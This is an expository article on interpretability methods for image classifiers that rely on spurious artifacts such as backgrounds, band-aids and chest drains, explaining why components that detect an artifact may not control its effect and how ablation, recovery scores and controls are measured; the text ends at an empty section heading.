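# Detection versus control: why a model component that detects a spurious artifact may fail to remove its effect on predictions

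## Spurious artifacts, model components, and the difference between detecting and controlling

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several classes. It learns from labelled examples, but the labels alone do not determine which property of the picture it will use. If most photographs of ducks also show a lake, the lake predicts the label almost as well as the duck does. A property like this is called a spurious artifact, and a network that comes to depend on it is said to have learned a shortcut. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, can try to fix this by finding the part of the network that responds to the artifact and switching it off, but the predictions may hardly change.

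Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, reported a result of this kind for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of images of landbirds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. CLIP classified 68.81% of the images correctly overall, but only 22.43% in the worst combination of bird and background. Random guessing would get 50%, so the background was very probably overriding the bird. The team then looked inside the network for features that were more active, on average, on images with a given background than on images without it. The images that activated these features most showed land and water scenes. Setting the features to zero, one layer at a time, left accuracy in the worst group between 22.43% and 24.61%. At six of the twelve layers,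 neither overall nor worst-group accuracy changed by even 0.01 percentage points.

The accuracy probably changed so little partly because of the selection rule. The team chose how many features to cut by trying to keep both accuracies high, and such a rule can select a setting that cuts almost nothing if cutting more does harm. When they accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, the best layer reached 36.6%, which is a real improvement but still worse than a coin flip.

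### Artifacts in medical images

A spurious artifact is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Core evidence consists of the properties that justify the label.

Many documented cases come from medicine. In the best-known case, described in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025), band-aids appear mostly next to benign lesions in collections of skin photographs, so networks trained to find melanoma learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Surgical skin markings, rulers and camera reflections also appear in this kind of data. Networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays have learned to recognize which hospital system took the scan, because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

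A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is a subtler example. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain and miss untreated patients. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which drain and disease always occurred together. Its accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of drain and disease was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data.

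These artifacts differ in ways that affect any attempt to remove them. A ruler has edges, whereas a slight brightness shift from a particular scanner covers the whole image. Pahde and colleagues point out that an artifact can also lie on top of the lesion, so that masking the artifact also hides the evidence beneath it, and that the network's representation of an artifact can be mixed up with its representation of something valid.

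### The Waterbirds dataset

Nobody can X-ray the same patient under identical conditions both with and without a drain. Artificial datasets avoid this problem, and researchers in this field most often use Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. It combines bird photographs from one collection with landscapes from another. Two labels (landbird, waterbird) and two backgrounds (land, water) give four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water make up most of the training set and are usually called the majority groups, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups.

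Several versions of the dataset exist. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests methods on one version where background and label agree in 95% of cases and another where they always agree. The second is much harder because the training data contain no minority examples, so the labels give no reason to prefer the bird to the background.

Average accuracy hides the damage, so the standard score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that ordinary training, averaged over two network designs, gave 96.8% accuracy overall and 75.8% in the worst group. Fel and colleagues built their own version with perfect agreement between label and background, where ordinary training reached only 51.6% in the worst group. The two worst-group figures come from different versions and networks, so the gap between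 them can't be used to rank the methods.

Each of the 256 birds in Fel and colleagues' test set appears on both backgrounds, so any difference between the classifier's outputs for the two pictures of one bird must come from the background.

### Looking inside a network

A network computes in layers, each of which transforms the numbers produced by the layer before it. The activation is the vector of numbers at a chosen layer for a given image. In many vision networks, the activation keeps a rough map of the image. For example, the aircraft classifier in Sharma (2026), *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, has 768 numbers at each position in a seven-by-seven grid at its last stage before the final decision.

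Cutting the network at a layer splits it into an encoder, which turns an image $x$ into an activation $z = f(x)$, and a readout, which turns that activation into class scores $s(z)$. Any information the readout uses about the image must be in $z$, but the readout doesn't have to use everything in $z$, and this causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can read or alter. It may be a single neuron (one of the numbers in the activation), a direction in the space of activations, or the activations at one location in the image.

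A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations, $z$, to predict whether some property is present. It computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot z + b$. If it does well on new images, the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe is not part of the network, so the network's output does not depend on it.

A concept direction is a direction in activation space that researchers use to represent a property. They can use the probe's weights $w$, or subtract the average activation without the property from the average with it. Fel and colleagues used the second method to get their background direction, from 64 birds shown on both backgrounds. The two methods can give different directions, so the choice between them can affect removal.

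Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second model that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \sum_j a_j(z)\, n_j + b + \varepsilon(z)$$

Here $n_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ adds, $a_j(z)$ is how strongly the feature is active (zero for most features on any one input), $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(z)$ is the error, or the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reproduce. In the CLIP study the activations had 768 dimensions and the dictionary had 49,152 entries. People judge afterwards what a feature stands for, usually by looking at the images on which it is most active.

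Ablation switches a component off by setting it to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on another input. SAE features can be ablated in two ways. Sharma encodes the activation, sets one feature to zero, decodes the result and runs the rest of the network on it. This also feeds the SAE's reconstruction error into the classifier, so Sharma ran comparisons in which the activation passed through the SAE with no feature removed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), the ablation subtracts only the feature's contribution, $a_j(z)\,n_j$, from the activation.

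Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation or subtracts one. Joseph and colleagues used a similar method, fixing a feature's activation at a chosen strength across the whole image, to test which CLIP features could change the output. They set 12,000 features from the last layer to a very high value, and 1,322 passed the threshold for a strong effect concentrated on a few words. Many of the others spread their effect over hundreds of words, and some had little or no effect. The team acknowledges that a feature may fail this test because the high value drives the network into states it never normally reaches. Even so, being in the dictionary does not guarantee that a feature can control the output.

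### Encoding, reliance and control

Three questions about an artifact tend to run together, and they need separate experiments.

- **Encoding:** do the activations contain the artifact? Detection, meaning how well a component's value tells inputs with the artifact from inputs without it, answers this.
- **Reliance:** how much does the classifier's output change when only the artifact changes?
- **Control:** how much of that reliance disappears when somebody alters this particular component?

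A network can encode an artifact without relying on it for its predictions. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer network on images without a synthetic microscope lens, then showed it images that had one. The early layers encoded the lens, as they would any conspicuous shape, and the last few layers filtered it out. The team then kept the network fixed and changed only the audit images, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens also rose, to as much as 12% of the total across all the concepts tested. The network could not have learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma, because no training image contained it, so the probe was picking up a pattern in the audit data.

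*Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026) reports a similar result. Shortcut patterns isolated in a network that had learned the shortcut were still separable in a network trained without the bias. Training can also deliberately reduce a model's reliance on an artifact while leaving the artifact detectable. On the fully confounded Waterbirds dataset, Fel and colleagues penalized the readout's use of the background direction, which raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to at least 93%. The original background detector still worked almost perfectly under three of those penalties.

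The difference between detecting and controlling matters when interpreting a failed ablation. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied chest X-rays with text stamped in the corner. One attention head, a unit that sets how much information the network draws from each patch of the image, concentrated on the corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. Switching it off in a diagnostic classifier changed the predicted label for 10 of the 200 images. Labels changed no more often in images where the head had focused on the corner (4.9%) than in the others (5.2%). Switching off three suspicious heads together changed about 10% of labels, and these changes weren't concentrated in the affected images either.

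Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the text signal. They may be right, but their causal test painted over the text and tracked where the head's attention went, not whether the diagnosis changed. Their experiments therefore don't rule out the possibility that this classifier hardly used the text, which would leave little reliance to remove. A null result on control means little until someone has measured how much the classifier relies on the artifact.

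A component can detect an artifact that affects the output without controlling that effect. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) demonstrates this on a related problem. It studies how speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, affects a network that reconstructs hidden parts of a scene. Speckle predicts no label, but it harms the reconstruction. Because the scenes were synthetic, Singh and Krishna knew what the network would have computed without speckle. They found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle and restored their clean values. This recovered −2.5% of the damage, meaning the output got very slightly worse. Restoring 64 other neurons, all in an early layer, recovered 44.1% of the damage on new scenes, and 96.5% of that gain remained even when the speckle-selective neurons were held at their noisy values.

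The result does not carry straight over to classifiers. When Singh and Krishna tried land-cover classification, the 64 neurons gave no clear benefit, and only restoring the entire layer did. Still, they cite earlier work on classification that supports the warning that a component may detect an artifact without controlling its effect. In that work, Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity for a class is a poor predictor of the effect of ablating it.

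So when a classifier relies on an artifact, a component detects it, and ablating the component barely helps, the possible causes are these:

1. The detector is not what the classifier reads. The readout may take the artifact from a different direction in the same activations.
2. The component captures only part of the artifact. An SAE may divide "water background" among many features, and removing one leaves the rest.
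3. The influence has spread through the network. Wang and Lu point out that an artifact can remain detectable at its original place in the image when that place no longer controls the decision.
4. The removal destroys useful evidence too. The artifact's effect shrinks, but the classifier loses part of the bird or the lesion along with it, and accuracy fails to improve.

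## Measuring detection, removal and recovery

To tell these causes apart, researchers need to measure how well a component detects the artifact and how much of the artifact's effect disappears when they ablate the component. Both measurements are easy to compute but also to misinterpret, and the second depends heavily on the ablation method.

### Detection scores

A common detection score is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one image with a ruler and one without, at random. The AUROC is the probability that the component has the higher value on the image with the ruler, with ties counting as half:

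$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(c(x^+) > c(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(c(x^+) = c(x^-)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the component's value, $x^+$ is an image with the artifact and $x^-$ is one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every image with the artifact has a higher value than every image without it. The AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so dividing them all by a thousand leaves it unchanged. A component can therefore detect an artifact perfectly while adding almost nothing to the activation.

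Selectivity instead compares a component's average values on images with and without the artifact, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. For a component that is never negative, one version is $(\mu_+ - \mu_-)/(\mu_+ + \mu_-)$. This is 0 if the component is equally active on both kinds of image and 1 if it is active only on images with the artifact. Researchers who work with linear probes also use "selectivity" to mean a probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. They subtract the control accuracy because a probe that does well on random labels is probably memorizing.

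None of these formulas includes the classifier's output, so replacing the entire readout would leave every score unchanged. The scores measure the correlation between a component and an artifact, which depends on the images used. If rulers mostly appear next to large lesions, a component that responds to lesion size will get a good AUROC for rulers.

An experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cleanly separates detection from removal. It was part of an audit of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs trained on language models. Chanin shuffled the directions in a trained SAE's dictionary, so that each feature was still active on the same inputs but added some other feature's direction. In the detection test, a classifier restricted to the five most informative features had an accuracy of 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it. A score for removing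 spurious correlations by ablating features (defined below) fell from 0.208 to −0.002. Detection scores also need a baseline, since an SAE with random weights still reached 0.744 on the detection test.

### The case for testing by intervention

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, argue that researchers should test an interpretation by intervening on the model. If a feature stands for references to Paris, increasing it should make a language model mention Paris more. They point to what Wattenberg and Viégas call a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features people find useful for predicting a model's behavior aren't the ones they use to steer it.

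They propose two metrics. The intervention success rate measures how often increasing a feature makes the matching concept appear in the output. The coherence-intervention tradeoff measures how much of this success is possible before the text becomes incoherent. Another language model rates the text's grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. They tested ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and snow, on 210 open-ended prompts. The same steering strength has different effects in different methods, so they compared methods by how far each edit moved the activation. Success varied a lot between features and models, and the edits often damaged the text so much that asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

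For an image classifier, the natural counterpart of coherence is accuracy on images without the artifact. But the argument only partly carries over, because Bhalla and colleagues add a concept and the task here is to remove one. Raising a ruler feature to a high value may show that the network *can* respond to it, but not that the network relied on it for ordinary photographs. A failed intervention is also weak evidence against an interpretation, because a network can encode rulers without relying on them.

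### Ways to remove a component

"Switching off" a component can mean several operations. In the table, $z$ is the activation, $z'$ is the altered activation and $v$ is a unit vector.

| Operation | New value | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The component becomes 0 | Zero means that the artifact is absent |
| Mean ablation | The component becomes its average over a set of inputs | The average is neutral |
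| Resampling ablation | The component takes its value from another input | The other input lacks the artifact and brings in nothing else that matters |
| Projection | $z' = z - (v \cdot z)\,v$ | One direction carries the artifact and nothing useful |
| Clamping | The component becomes a chosen constant | The constant means the same thing on every input |
| Negative steering | $z' = z - \alpha v$ | The same amount $\alpha$ suits every input |

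Zero is a normal value for an SAE feature, because most features are inactive on most inputs, but it can be far from a neuron's usual values. Suppose a neuron averages 5.0 on clean images and 6.0 on images with a ruler. The ruler raises the neuron's activation by 1.0 on average, but zero ablation lowers it by 6.0 on the ruler images and gives the readout an input it may never have received in training. A drop in accuracy after zero ablation is therefore very weak evidence about the ruler's effect on predictions.

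Mean ablation avoids such extreme values, but the result depends on which images are averaged. If half the images have rulers, the neuron's overall average is 5.5, so mean ablation gives every image half of the ruler signal. Averaging over only the clean images gives 5.0, which removes the signal. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses mean ablation to evaluate a whole dictionary of features. The test replaces the part of the activation that the dictionary reproduces with its average, then compares the damage to task performance with the damage from averaging the entire activation. If the damage is about the same, the dictionary contains most of what the model needs for the task.

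Resampling keeps the component's activation within its normal range, but a random donor image may still carry the artifact, and in a biased dataset it often will. Makelov and colleagues also use a more careful swap, taking the replacement activation from an input that differs only in the property they want to edit. They treat the resulting change in behavior as the ground truth and judge smaller edits against it. With Waterbirds, the equivalent is to take the activation from an image of the same bird on the other background.

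Projecting out the weight direction of a linear probe can make removal look more complete than it is. The probe's weighted sum becomes identical on every image, so its AUROC drops to exactly 0.5 by construction, regardless of how the artifact affects the classifier. A new probe trained on the altered activations may still detect the artifact along another direction. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier method by Ravfogel and colleagues that trains one linear classifier after another to find and remove the unwanted concept. Projection also has the zero problem, since it sets the coordinate along $v$ to zero. Moving the coordinate to its clean average instead can fix this.

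Clamping and steering can push a feature's value below zero, which goes further than removing it. For example, one test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) sets selected features to between −25 and −200 whenever they become active, to try to make a language model forget dangerous biology. The paper argues that zero ablation is a stronger test of whether a group of features isolates a concept. Steering a few important features can be enough to change behavior even when the concept is spread over many others, while zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the researchers have found all of the features that represent it. Somebody who just wants a working classifier may not mind overcorrecting. But the success of a large negative push isn't evidence that the component captured the artifact, because the push may be cancelling out other features that still represent it.

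The strength of an intervention is also hard to choose. Bhalla and colleagues considered it naive to set a feature to the same constant on every input, because that constant can have drastically different effects on different inputs. They instead set the feature to a multiple of the largest feature value on each input. A related problem with negative steering is that it subtracts the same amount from an image whether or not the image contains a ruler.

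### Keeping the reconstruction error out of the ablation

Write $\hat z$ for an SAE's reconstruction of an activation, so that $z = \hat z + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error. The two ways to ablate feature $k$ are then:

$$\text{from the reconstruction:} \quad z' = \hat z - a_k n_k = z - a_k n_k - \varepsilon$$

$$\text{from the original activation:} \quad z' = z - a_k n_k$$

The first method removes both the feature and the error. If the error contains details of the bird's plumage, accuracy may fall even though the feature is unrelated to plumage. If the error contains some of the background, we may mistakenly attribute the effect of removing that background to the feature. The second method changes only the feature's contribution, so it is better for measuring what one feature does.

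For their spurious-correlation tests, Karvonen and colleagues compute the reconstruction error, alter the features and then add the error back, because the error may be large enough to destabilize the result. This is algebraically the same as subtracting from the original activation. They leave the error out of a test that edits a language model's facts about cities and Nobel Prize winners, where adding it back often lowered one of the scores by about 0.02. Bhalla and colleagues also leave the error out, but they are evaluating whole interpretability methods, and a method that reconstructs activations badly should arguably score lower.

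Sharma ablated aircraft features from the reconstruction and corrected for the error using the comparison runs described earlier. After this correction, suppressing any one of eight selected features slightly reduced the evidence for the correct aircraft, especially when Sharma suppressed it at every location in the image, but did not change any predicted class. Even with the correction, this method tests the feature in a slightly different network from the one people would deploy.

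Subtracting from the original activation leaves any trace of the artifact in $\varepsilon$ in place, so even ablating every relevant feature may not remove the artifact.

### The recovery score

Choose a measure $M$, such as accuracy, and evaluate it on images with the artifact before and after the ablation. Then choose a reference value that represents success. Recovery is the share of the gap that the ablation closes:

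$$R = \frac{M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}}{M_{\text{reference}} - M_{\text{before}}}$$

The denominator measures how much harm the artifact does, and the numerator measures how much of that harm the ablation undoes. $R$ is 0 if the ablation undoes none of the harm, 1 if it undoes all of it, negative if it adds to the harm, and above 1 if it overshoots.

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on images without an artifact and 50% accurate on the same images with it. A component detects the artifact with an AUROC of 0.99, and ablating this component raises accuracy to 58%. Recovery is then

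$$R = \frac{58 - 50}{90 - 50} = 0.2$$

Given a random pair of images, one with the artifact and one without, the component ranks them correctly 99 times in 100, but ablating it recovers only a fifth of the lost accuracy. Both results can hold because the AUROC measures how well the component tracks the artifact, while $R$ compares two sets of predictions.

Accuracy can also hide a substantial change. Take one image where the true class leads the wrong class by 1.0 when there is no artifact. The artifact adds 3.0 to the wrong class, so the lead becomes −2.0 and the prediction is wrong. An ablation cuts the artifact's contribution from 3.0 to 1.2. The lead is now 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and recovery measured on the lead is

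$$R = \frac{-0.2 - (-2.0)}{1.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{1.8}{3.0} = 0.6$$

So the ablation has removed 60% of the effect on the scores, but the prediction is still wrong, which means recovery for this image is 0 when measured on the prediction.

In general, if the clean lead is $m$ and the artifact takes away $e$, the lead after ablation is $m - (1-R)e$. The prediction becomes correct only when

$$R > 1 - \frac{m}{e}$$

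Here the threshold is two thirds. An image with a clean lead of 0.3 would need more than 90% of the same effect removed, while an image with a clean lead of 2.0 would need just over a third. Images with weak core evidence are therefore the last to recover. If most images in a minority group have similar leads, the group's accuracy may barely change over many improvements in removal and then rise suddenly.

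Makelov and colleagues use the difference in scores between two possible answers because it is more sensitive than accuracy and can pick up components that contribute consistently without being decisive. Sharma similarly found a small loss of evidence and no changed labels. But a patient receives only the diagnosis, so it makes sense to report both the score difference and accuracy.

### Choosing the reference

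The cleanest reference is the same classifier's output on the same image without the artifact. If an ablation removes exactly the artifact's influence, $R$ will be 1. This reference requires paired images, and editing a ruler out of a real photograph may leave blurred skin that the classifier may respond to.

Every Waterbirds picture has a background, so there is no artifact-free version. Moving a landbird from water to land replaces a misleading background with a helpful one. Suppose the correct class leads by $m$ without any background effect, land adds $c$ to that lead, and water subtracts $c$. If the land picture is the reference, an ablation that removes the background's entire effect raises the lead on the water picture from $m - c$ to $m$, which is only halfway to the reference value of $m + c$. Recovery is therefore 0.5, and a recovery of 1 would mean that the classifier responds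 to the water picture as if it had a land background. A better reference for this dataset is the average of the leads on the two pictures.

The other option is an unbiased classifier trained on data where artifact and label are independent. The spurious correlation removal (SCR) score in SAEBench does this for text. One of its datasets consists of short professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. The procedure is as follows:

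1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. It can use profession, gender or both.
2. Train a separate probe to predict gender, and select the SAE features that contribute most to that probe.
3. Set those features to zero, and test the first classifier, without retraining it, on a balanced set with all four combinations.

The score is then

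$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. This is the recovery formula with an unbiased classifier as the reference. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) puts it in plain terms, 1 means that the ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation and 0 means that it recovers none.

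An unbiased classifier is a demanding reference because it may have learned distinctions that the biased one did not. If gender was enough to separate the training examples, training put little pressure on the biased classifier to learn the finer differences between professors' and nurses' work. It would then perform worse than the unbiased classifier even if gender were removed perfectly. A low score could therefore mean that the features failed to capture gender, or that the biased classifier had learned little else that distinguishes the two professions.

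SCR is easier than the image problem in one respect. Its classifier reads directly from the layer where the ablation happens, so there are no later layers through which the artifact could still influence the answer.

Chanin's audit raises doubts about using SCR to rank SAEs, and Chanin recommends avoiding the metric. On synthetic data, a dictionary made from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, possibly because any gain in balanced accuracy raises the score, whichever features caused it. The recovery ratio can still be useful for studying a single intervention on a single classifier, but these problems are a good reason to check what else the intervention did.

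### Control experiments

An ablation can change predictions just by disturbing the network, so its effect should be compared with the effect of ablating other components of the same size. When the components are features, the controls should be active about as often and about as strongly as the features under test. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features isn't enough if most of them are almost always inactive.

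*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this for SAE features in four setups of small language models. It took features strongly associated with a particular next word and subtracted each one's contribution from the activation. A feature passed if this hurt prediction of its word significantly more than prediction elsewhere. The paper matched each feature with up to three controls, which were features from the same layer with similar activity but different associated words. Of the 405 features with enough data, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls.

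So the association was informative about what the features did, but fewer than half passed. Some of the failures may come from the test itself. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A feature that fails one test may therefore still have an effect.

Matching controls on activity may not be enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied models in which a single direction dominates the activations. The features with the largest ablation effects were often those that reconstruct this direction, and they differed between SAE training runs. Ablating such a feature could do a lot of damage without providing evidence about an artifact. In networks like these, the controls should also match the feature's contribution to the dominant direction.

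### Side effects on clean images

The same ablation should also be run on images without the artifact, to check whether its effect is specific to the artifact. For the image whose lead was −2.0, an intervention that shrinks every score to a tenth of its size would change the lead to −0.2. This gives the same recovery of 0.6, even though the intervention removes nothing specific to the artifact. On the clean image, it would reduce the lead from 1.0 to 0.1, while a targeted ablation would leave it at 1.0.

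Accuracy can mislead in a similar way when it starts below chance. CLIP's accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group was 22.43%. If the reference accuracy were 90%, an ablation that destroyed all useful information would raise accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, and its recovery score would be 0.41.

SAEBench has a related measure for text called targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Researchers train one probe for each of several professions, ablate the features that matter for one profession, and compare the drop in its probe's accuracy with the average drop for the others. A high score means that the ablation mainly affected the intended profession. This score was also unreliable in Chanin's audit. When ten features were ablated, rerunning the test on the same SAE gave a standard deviation equal to 39% of the mean. For a classifier with a known artifact, accuracy on clean images is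 a simpler and more relevant measure.

Another approach is to set a limit on side effects before looking for the best ablation. SAEBench's forgetting test includes only interventions that keep accuracy above 0.99 on unrelated questions that the original model got right. Any such search over settings needs a separate set of images for the final score, or the best result may be partly luck.

### Positive controls

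If an ablation has no measured effect, researchers need to know that their experiment could have detected one. The simplest check is to replace the entire activation at the chosen layer with the activation from the artifact-free version of the image. If the readout has no other input, recovery must be 1, and any other result points to a mistake in the code. Passing this check doesn't show that the experiment can detect the effect of a small component.

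As a harder check, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* calculated the direction in the activation that should most directly affect each word's score, then ablated that direction. This positive control worked as intended in two of the four setups, where the test detected 90% of these directions. In the other two, the ablation frequently had the wrong relative effect, so the control could not validate the test. In the two valid setups, 40% of the associated features passed and none of the matched controls did. The main finding still holds, but a feature's failure in the other two setups is hard to interpret.

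Positive controls can also be badly designed. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that can turn seven clinical signs of melanoma up or down. To check it, they trained classifiers to each recognize one known sign and tested whether changing that sign moved the classifier's score the most. The check failed for blue-whitish veil. Hardly any training images showed a veil, so the "high veil" and "low veil" groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. The classifier had probably learned to recognize blood vessels instead. The team then paired images that differed in one sign and were similar in the other six. All 16 new controls, which covered four other signs, passed.

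For negative controls, they trained classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels. The first control's largest response was only 0.023 times the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, but its scores hardly varied on any images. Dividing each classifier's responses by the spread of its scores raised the ratio to 0.47. Some responses across 18 such controls were also statistically significant, although none of these classifiers had learned from real labels. A significant effect is therefore not enough, and raw score changes from different classifiers need to be put on a common scale before they are compared.

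### When the denominator is small

Recovery is a ratio, and it becomes erratic when the artifact does little harm. For example, if accuracy on 500 test images is 90% without the artifact and 88% with it, an ablation that happens to correct five images raises accuracy by one percentage point, giving a recovery of 0.5. If it instead causes five more errors, recovery is −0.5. In Muhumuza and Kalenzi's X-ray study, the denominator, which is the accuracy lost to the artifact, could have been close to zero, in which case no ablation could have produced a meaningful recovery score.

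The same thing happens on single images. If an artifact changes the lead by 0.01 and the ablation changes it by 0.05 for an unrelated reason, that image has a recovery of 5 and can distort an average over hundreds of others. It is safer to average the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, and to report both differences next to the ratio.

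## Why the best detector of an artifact may not be what the classifier reads

Ablating a perfect ruler detector achieves nothing if the classifier ignores rulers, or if it reads them from another direction in the same activations.

### Artifacts that a network encodes but does not use

Networks can retain irrelevant information until close to their output. Rane and colleagues trained 90 small networks on simulated images, where they knew which properties influenced the image and which influenced the label. Thirteen properties were visible but had no bearing on the label. Two layers before the final score, these thirteen accounted for 72% to 84% of the variation traceable to a known cause. One layer later they accounted for 32% to 46%, and in the score itself for 1% or 2%. A search for detectors two layers before the score would therefore find many that barely affect it.

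A probe can also score highly on an artifact the network doesn't use if that artifact is correlated with something the network does represent. For example, if a lens and melanoma usually appear together in the test images, a probe can predict the lens from the network's representation of melanoma. This probably explains the high probe score for the lens in the skin-cancer network described earlier, which was trained on images without lenses.

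ICON decomposition is designed to avoid this by considering all the variables together. It searches for a combination of artifacts and diagnoses that varies as closely as possible with some combination of activations, then repeats the search on what is left over. It then divides the explained variance among the original variables, assigning any overlap between two variables to the stronger one. Because the diagnosis is one of the variables, an artifact that is merely correlated with it is assigned little of the variance.

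In the network trained without the lens, ICON's figure for the lens was below 1% in the last two layers, regardless of how strongly the lens correlated with melanoma in the test images. Rane and colleagues also trained nine networks with the lens in 10% to 90% of the melanoma images. ICON's figure for the lens in the final scores rose from about zero in the network trained without the lens to 43% in the most biased one. The accuracy that the networks gained from the lens also rose, from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

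A second test used a network that did rely on the lens. The team added timestamps to some test images that contained a lens. No training image had a timestamp, so the network could not have learned to use one. The probe's score for the timestamp still rose as timestamps and lenses became more correlated, while ICON's score stayed below 1%.

ICON's rule for shared variance is a convention, and it could hide a weaker artifact that the classifier uses. The method also only observes the network. Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with targeted tests, and they did so for a network that predicts age from brain scans. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex. After accounting for age and the other candidate variables, they found no significant link between the network's prediction and either employment status or sex. Retired people are older, which probably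 explains the probe's ranking of employment.

Probes can still be useful as a warning, because a probe score can track reliance across a set of networks even when it is badly wrong about one network on one set of images. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) reports that a quantity computed from probes reliably signals harmful reliance on shortcuts. Even in the skin-cancer experiment, the raw probe score was higher for networks trained with the lens than for the clean one, with most of the increase between no lenses and 10%.

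In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, whether the shortcut patterns predicted the label also depended on the mix of test images. They stopped predicting it when the images no longer had the bias. In the network trained without the bias, they became predictive again when the researchers restored the biased mix, although the network had not changed. In the shortcut-trained network, weakening the image regions that carried the patterns changed how much the predictions depended on them, so the patterns were more than a by-product there.

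*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied tiny networks that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read off how deeply nested the current position was, but ablating the directions they found had almost no effect. Cutting the single attention link that looks up the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse, which provides a positive control within the same network. These networks have only two layers with one attention head each, and nobody has shown that the contrast is as clear in large ones.

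### Readable in one place, used in another

A detector's location matters as well as its direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the others, and the network computes its answer from CLS. Huang and Chang trained this network to count up to ten black squares and rectangles, and it got every test image right.

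They then swapped tokens between images. For example, one image has a square and a rectangle, and a second has only the square. The square is identical in both, so copying its token from the first image into the second should change nothing if the token describes only the square. In the middle layers, however, this copy changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. Yet linear probes trained on object tokens from these layers predicted the count poorly.

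In the last layers, by contrast, probes on object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but swapping those tokens no longer changed the answer. Similarly, probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only near the end.

| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Count hard to read; swap changes the answer | Count easy to read; swap has no effect |
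| CLS | Count easy to read; swap has no effect | Count easy to read; swap changes the answer |

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still copying information from the object tokens into CLS in the middle layers, which would overwrite any earlier change to CLS. They call this account preliminary. Part of the result follows from the design, because the object tokens have no route to the answer after the last layer. The middle-layer result is also less paradoxical than it sounds, because the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, whereas a swap only had to change the answer from one count to another. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into one with only the rectangle, the answer went from 1 to 2 and never to 3, so the token seems to have carried a rough signal that there were more objects.

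The study covers only one network and 20 pairs of images, and the count it examines is core evidence, not an artifact. Still, it shows how choosing where to ablate by probe accuracy can seem sensible and go wrong. That method could easily have led to the CLS token in the middle layers or the object tokens at the end, where changes had no effect.

### What projection does to the score

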